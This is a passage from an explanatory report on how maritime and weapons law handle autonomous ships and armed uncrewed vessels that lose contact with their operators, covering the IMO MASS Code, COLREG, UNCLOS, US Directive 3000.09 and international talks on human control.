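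Autonomy and continuous human control are compatible while the link works. An ordinary autopilot steers without intervention, but an officer can still switch it off. The Code's definition requires only that the equipment can determine its actions without a person, whether or not one could step in. If the link fails, the ship still acts by itself, but nobody can step in. Friedman's objection is therefore much more convincing for a crewless ship out of contact than for autonomous ships in general.

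Friedman also cites the rules on minimum manning as a sign that full autonomy is unattainable, and asks whether remote operation could consist of computers on ship and shore exchanging data. The adopted text weakens both points, because remote operators can fill the required positions from shore and the Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person.

Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, puts the difficulty in practical terms. The Code always names a responsible master, so there need be no gap in operational responsibility. The danger is a "capability gap", in which the master is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act on it. Neves da Luz reads the Code as setting conditions of four kinds, and they can be applied to the hour in mid-ocean:

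| Condition | During the outage |
|---|---|
| The master has accurate, timely information | No, only the last report and the plan |
| The master has time to step in | No, unless the danger develops slowly enough to wait |
| Lines of authority are clear | Yes, if the centre has kept one master in charge |
| Investigators can reconstruct events later | Yes, if the ship's log survives |

This is more useful to a flag state than calling it a contradiction, because it identifies what to fix. A second network helps with the first two conditions, and a slower speed or a route away from traffic also helps with the second. None of these measures closes the gap completely, and a flag state that approves the ship accepts the gap that remains.

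The Code does not specify who pays if the ship hits a yacht during that hour. Neves da Luz distinguishes the master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the Code leaves to other law. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), one delegation at the session that adopted the Code stressed the importance of liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships. Under strict liability, an owner pays for damage even if no one proves a mistake, so a court would not need to decide whether a master who saw nothing had been careless.

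### Keeping a lookout

The COLREG collision rules are binding on vessels of every size on the high seas. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other means that suit the conditions, to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision.

On the container ship, a remote operator can keep watch through cameras and microphones while the link works. IMO accepts that remote operators may keep a safe watch from shore. When the link fails, only the ship's software keeps watch. Whether that satisfies Rule 5 depends on whether the rule requires human "sight and hearing".

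One can argue that the rule applies to the vessel and concerns the result, so a camera that detects a fishing boat at night serves its purpose better than a tired officer who misses it. One can also argue that the drafters in 1972 had people in mind, and that a "full appraisal" takes judgement. The harbour tests described earlier give the second argument some support, since the best model picked an acceptable path in only 68% of scenes.

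The MASS Code is closer to the first view. It allows situational awareness to be an autonomous function and calls for the navigation system to monitor and analyse the ship's surroundings continuously. But under the Code, ships must still comply with COLREG, a treaty that a voluntary code can't amend. Until governments change Rule 5 or courts interpret it, a flag state that approves a lookout by software alone takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

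The Code also gives an uncrewed ship no privilege over conventional ships. Under COLREG, however, most other vessels must keep clear of a vessel that is "not under command", meaning that exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. A ship that depended on its operator for steering might qualify if it unexpectedly lost contact, provided it could switch on the right signal lights by itself. A ship that could still steer itself would not qualify, and a planned gap in contact probably would not count as exceptional.

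### What the flag state has to control

Under article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), each state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag. States exercise this control through laws, inspections and certificates, so a ship that loses its communications link for an hour does not put its flag state in breach. The state would find it much harder to show that it had met its duty if it had approved the ship without asking what the ship would do during such a loss.

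Article 94 also requires each ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications. Neves da Luz points out that the convention does not require the master to command from the bridge, so a master ashore can meet the requirement if the command is effective. Following the MASS Code helps a state show that the requirement is met, but a voluntary code does not automatically count among the generally accepted international rules that article 94 requires states to follow.

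Under the Code, only one master should be responsible for a ship at any time, though several may take turns during a voyage. The Code does not specify whether one master may be responsible for several ships at once. A joint IMO working group had supported that idea in principle, but Germany and its prospective co-sponsors proposed postponing the question until governments had some experience with the Code. The savings from having one person supervise six ships therefore depend partly on an open legal question. A centre could give each ship its own master and have one operator watch all six, but to follow the Code it would still need separate manning documents for each ship and a plan for sharing the watch.

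Friedman notes that ships have a right of innocent passage through other countries' territorial waters, but that a ship whose systems gather information unintentionally might threaten a coastal state's security and lose that right. This could disadvantage ships under close human supervision, because streaming video to their operators also sends pictures of a foreign coast abroad. The risk seems modest for an ordinary merchant ship, since UNCLOS refers to acts "aimed at" collecting information to the prejudice of the coastal state.

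### People in distress

Article 98 of UNCLOS requires states to make the masters of their ships help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, and go to rescue people in distress as fast as possible when this can reasonably be expected. A crewless ship has nobody to throw a line or lift an injured person. IMO therefore recommends a rescue plan for each ship, equipment that people can use without a crew's help, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay until they reach land.

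During the outage, the duty is difficult to fulfil, and equipment can't solve the problem. Suppose the ship receives a distress call from a yacht 20 nautical miles away, which it could reach in 80 minutes at 15 knots. The master ashore does not hear the call, and under the Code the navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without the master's approval. If the ship sails on for an hour until the link returns, it could then be 5 to 35 nautical miles from the yacht and would arrive 80 to 200 minutes after the call.

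The master has probably not broken the duty, because the call never reached them, but the yacht's crew still get no help from the ship. The owner could ask the master to approve a diversion in advance, so that the software would turn towards a confirmed distress position whenever contact was down. That would meet both clauses, but the software would have to distinguish genuine calls from false ones, which could draw the ship off its route, and approach people in the water without injuring them. Rescue is probably the strongest argument for keeping contact in mid-ocean, where an uncrewed ship may be the only vessel nearby.

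### Small vessels and national rules

Most uncrewed vessels at sea today are much smaller than 500 gross tonnage. IMO invites governments to apply the MASS Code to these smaller vessels "as far as practicable", so each country largely decides the rules for them.

The third edition of Britain's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels less than 24 metres long. A 7-metre survey boat can therefore get a British certificate under rules designed for small craft, instead of adapting rules for container ships. An uncrewed vessel of 35 metres is too long for the British annex and probably too small for the MASS Code to cover directly, so its owner has to work out a solution with the authorities.

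National rules don't exempt small boats from COLREG. A boat with a single camera has the same duty to keep a lookout as a container ship, but often has less power and bandwidth to do it.

### The road to a binding code

In 2022, after a review of how existing rules applied to autonomous ships, IMO aimed to adopt the Code in 2025, according to Marina Civil's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 106), 2-11 November 2022* (2022). It did not adopt it until May 2026. Work on a mandatory version is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

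IMO reports that several delegations called the target dates of 2030 for adoption and 2032 for entry into force unrealistic, and suggested moving entry into force to 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as its target for adoption but may revisit that date.

Before 2028, governments are supposed to learn from ships that use the voluntary Code, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. In early December 2026 this phase still had no framework, because the working group ran out of time in May to discuss one. The task passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The working group is also due to design a form for reporting experience and a database for the results.

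The contents of that form will matter a great deal for lost links. Neves da Luz argues that governments should test poor connectivity, competing alerts and overrides under time pressure, and that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than uneventful voyages. Ten ships that each sailed 5,000 hours a year would log 75,000 hours in 18 months. If long outages occurred once every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier Pacific example, the ships would have about 75 of them. Most would probably end without an accident, so a form that covered only accidents would record almost nothing about how the ships behaved during outages.

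Some delegations also thought the Code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity. They wanted IMO to analyse network capacity and consider oversight like that of the global maritime distress system. Germany's draft had proposed that flag states take degraded connectivity into account when they decide how many people a ship and its centre need. The adopted chapter on manning mentions system failures in general but not degraded connectivity. A binding code could include Germany's proposal and set the figures for delay, availability and response time that the voluntary Code leaves to each flag state.

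## Armed vessels out of contact

The MASS Code's remedy for lost contact is to avoid harming anyone in the meantime. That would solve only part of the problem for an armed vessel, which can lock its weapons but may have been sent out to attack something. If it is still allowed to attack while out of contact, someone must have decided beforehand what it can attack, and the facts behind that decision may have changed. The target could have surrendered, the war could have ended, or a friendly vessel could have entered the area.

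### Mines and torpedoes

Navies used weapons they could not recall long before they had software. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 drifted into shipping routes and kept killing civilians after the fighting ended. Hague Convention VIII, agreed in 1907, deals mainly with contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The convention's text, published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses.

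These limits are built into the weapon, so they work without any message from the people who launched it. The one-hour limit also restricts the area in danger. In a current of 1 knot, a loose mine drifts less than 2 km in an hour, compared with 311 km in a week. An anchored mine can stay armed for longer because its mooring holds it in place. A torpedo travels fast, but someone has aimed it at a particular ship, and the rule stops it from drifting on to hit another if it misses.

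The convention is therefore a precedent for accepting a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as something else confines the danger. But it gives only limited support to an uncrewed vessel that spends a week searching for targets, because its time limit was one hour and the mines of 1907 could not go looking for ships.

The convention is also weak as law. A US Naval War College article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure rather than contact. But the article finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

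### The US directive

The US policy in force appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. There seems to be no public report of an update, and on 23 September *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's review process as current.

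The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. Neither did the 2012 version, as the US think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Under the directive, the answer depends mainly on who selects the target:

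| | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Operator | Weapon | Weapon |
| Can an operator stop an attack? | Not necessarily | Yes, by design | Not necessarily |
| Does it need senior approval? | No | Yes, except for certain defensive uses | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |
| What it can do without contact | Attack targets an operator has already selected | Select targets, but nobody can intervene | Select targets within its approved limits |

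An operator can select a particular flotilla, but a type of ship or submarine is too broad to count as a selected target. A weapon programmed to attack any submarine of one class is therefore autonomous. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

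The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's text explicitly stated that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) notes also appeared in the 2012 version.

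Dropping the clause had a limited effect. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it does not count as semi-autonomous and normally needs senior approval. But once officials have approved an autonomous weapon, the directive does not require it to hold fire whenever it loses contact.

The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, and a weapon out of contact can only break off. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a week in a large stretch of sea could be acceptable if the commander intended it and the reviewers agreed.

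The rules are less clear for uncrewed vessels that defend themselves. An operator-supervised weapon that protects the vessel from equipment, such as an incoming drone, does not need senior approval. By definition, its operators must be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but nobody ashore can do so when the link is down. The directive does not specify whether the weapon must then stop firing, though it would be hard to call the weapon supervised if it continued.

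An update could tighten or loosen these rules. The June memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as AI that people can monitor and correct as needed. Read strictly, that requirement is harder for a vessel out of contact to meet than anything in the 2023 directive. But the memorandum also aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. A week after its release, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit people's judgement over the use of force.

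NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it, and future warfare that may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A submerged vehicle that chose its own targets would not fit the official's description. It would not fit the monitored arrangement either, because people could not monitor it without a communications link.

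### British and Red Cross positions

British policy, which covers the Royal Navy, is more explicit about human control without a communications link. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a vessel out of contact could still be under human control. But the same policy rules out "fully autonomous" weapons, and it is unclear how long a vessel could search for and attack targets by itself before it counted as one.

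The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and for restricting their use to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Since 2021 it has also recommended limits on how long, where and on what scale these weapons operate, and supervision that allows people to intervene and switch them off in time. A submerged vehicle can keep to limits on time and area, but people can hardly supervise it when no message can reach it.

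Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) supports a treaty banning weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". It warns that a machine would otherwise determine where, when and against what to use force. Limits set before launch address part of this concern because people choose the area, the period and the type of target, but the machine still selects the exact place, moment and vessel.

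### Does control require a live link?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A person must judge whether each attack is lawful and justified.
2. That judgement must reflect the facts at the time of the attack.
3. Those facts may change after the vessel loses contact.
4. Only a person with a live link can learn of the change and stop the attack.

Few people would reject the need for human judgement, but they can disagree about what counts as one attack. A commander who authorises a week's patrol as a single attack makes one judgement before departure, which covers every torpedo the vessel fires. If each torpedo is a separate attack, someone has to judge each one. Treating the patrol as a single attack becomes less plausible as it gets longer and the vessel has more possible targets, because the commander then knows less about what the vessel will hit.

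The requirement that judgement reflect the facts at the time of the attack is too strict if it allows no delay, because it would then rule out an ordinary torpedo that nobody can steer after launch. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, similarly argues that talk of humans in or on the loop falsely implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that what matters is the accountable human judgement made before a weapon is deployed.

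The comparison with conventional weapons works for short delays but weakens as the delay grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something happens to make an attack wrong. That chance is about 1 in 14,000 during a ten-minute torpedo run, 1 in 2,400 over an hour and 1 in 15 over a week. An autonomous weapon also adds uncertainty about what it will hit. The ICRC contrasts such "unpredictable" weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

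The weakest premise is that someone can stop the attack only through a live link. Crewed submarines also spend long periods out of contact, but their captains can judge a target on the spot. An uncrewed vessel has no captain on board to do this, but it may still receive a recall order by one-way broadcast, and its sensors can detect some changes, such as a submarine surfacing.

A live link doesn't guarantee control either. The ferry experiment showed that people with little time and no warning may step in too late. Someone who approves a sonar contact every few minutes without understanding it contributes little judgement of their own.

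How recent a person's judgement must be depends on how quickly the relevant facts could change, and a live link is the most direct way to keep it recent. Requiring a live link without exception would ban attacks by untethered underwater vehicles at long range, since no available link can give a person continuous control there. A surface vessel could comply by locking its weapons when contact failed, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link.

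### A submarine hunt lasting a week

Suppose a navy sends an underwater vehicle with torpedoes to search a square of sea 100 km on each side. The vehicle travels at 4 knots and can detect a submarine up to 5 km away on either side. In a week it travels about 1,240 km and searches 12,400 square kilometres, enough to cover the square roughly once. If its torpedoes had to become harmless an hour after the vehicle was launched, similar to the 1907 Hague Convention's one-hour limit for unanchored mines, it could search less than 1% of the square while armed.

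Hunting submarines is in some ways well suited to a decision made before launch. Almost every submarine operating at depth in the open ocean is military, so a vehicle that hunts them is far less likely to kill civilians than one that hunts surface ships. Planners can mark the area on a chart, and a clock can lock the torpedoes after seven days.

Identifying the target is much harder. Russia, China, India and Iran all operate Kilo-class submarines, so recognising the class does not show whose submarine it is. The navy might retrain the vehicle's software on fresh recordings before each patrol. But Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and that testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one.

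How the US directive treats the patrol depends on the vehicle's orders. If it is ordered to attack any submarine of one class, it is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval. If an operator has selected a particular submarine, the vehicle is semi-autonomous and may not need that approval, but it then has to recognise the same submarine days later.

The directive does not apply to mines. During the Cold War the US Navy had CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the seabed that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo. A similar mine would presumably fall outside the directive today, even though it could wait longer than a week and attack without anyone's approval. Its anchor limits where it can start an attack but does not keep its target information up to date.

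Four events during the week show what each form of contact could add:

| Event | Could the vehicle detect it? | Could a broadcast help? | What would a live link add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire begins | No | Yes | An immediate order to stop |
| An allied submarine enters the area | Perhaps, from its sound | Yes, if its navy reports the move | A person to check the sonar data |
| A neutral submarine of the target class enters | Probably not | Only if people ashore know about it | A person to check the data, who might also be wrong |
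| An enemy submarine surfaces to surrender | It could detect the surfacing | Only if people ashore find out in time | A person to interpret what is happening |

A one-way broadcast can alert the vehicle to the ceasefire, which limits on target, area and time can't do. At the 300 bits per second of the low-frequency submarine transmitters described earlier, a 1,000-bit order, long enough to include an authentication code, would take just over 3 seconds to send. If the vehicle came up to listen every 12 hours, the chance of an undetected change between broadcasts would fall to about 1 in 200, using the earlier figure of 1% a day and assuming that people ashore learned of every change at once.

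The navy then has to decide what the vehicle should do when it misses a broadcast. If the vehicle may attack unless it receives a recall, jamming the broadcast lets a mistaken attack go ahead. If its permission to attack expires unless a broadcast renews it, a missed broadcast locks the torpedoes. If each broadcast had a 95% chance of getting through, the torpedoes would be locked for about 5% of the patrol, which is a modest drawback. It would be much more serious if an enemy destroyed the transmitter, because the whole fleet would be disarmed within 12 hours.

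Renewing permission to attack does little to protect a neutral submarine. The navy would have to order the vehicle to attack only one submarine that it can recognise reliably, or keep everyone else's submarines out of the area, though it can't force neutral countries to stay away. A rule against attacking anything on the surface would protect a submarine that had surfaced to surrender, but it would also spare some that had surfaced for other reasons.

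It is hard to argue that a vehicle is under human control when it patrols for a week with orders to attack a whole class of target and cannot receive a recall. Someone is accountable for sending it, but nobody has judged whether to attack the particular submarine it sinks. Human control is much easier to defend for a vehicle that hunts one identified submarine and needs new permission every 12 hours, even though it never has a live link.

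### Geneva and the US–China talks

No treaty yet specifies which of these patrols would be acceptable. On 21 November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, WFTV reports. The conference did not agree to a proposal by Brazil and six other countries to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

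Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly and that arms producers including the US, Israel and Russia opposed this. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one country can block a rule on lost contact. The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that led to a separate meeting in New York, Human Rights Watch reports.

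The US and China also discussed human control that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

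Bessent described the agreement in two ways that have different consequences for the submarine hunt. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. That would rule out a vehicle that selects its own target while out of contact. He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who sends the vehicle out meets that condition, regardless of what the vehicle attacks six days later.

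An earlier agreement between the two countries was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement does not cover a vehicle armed with conventional torpedoes.
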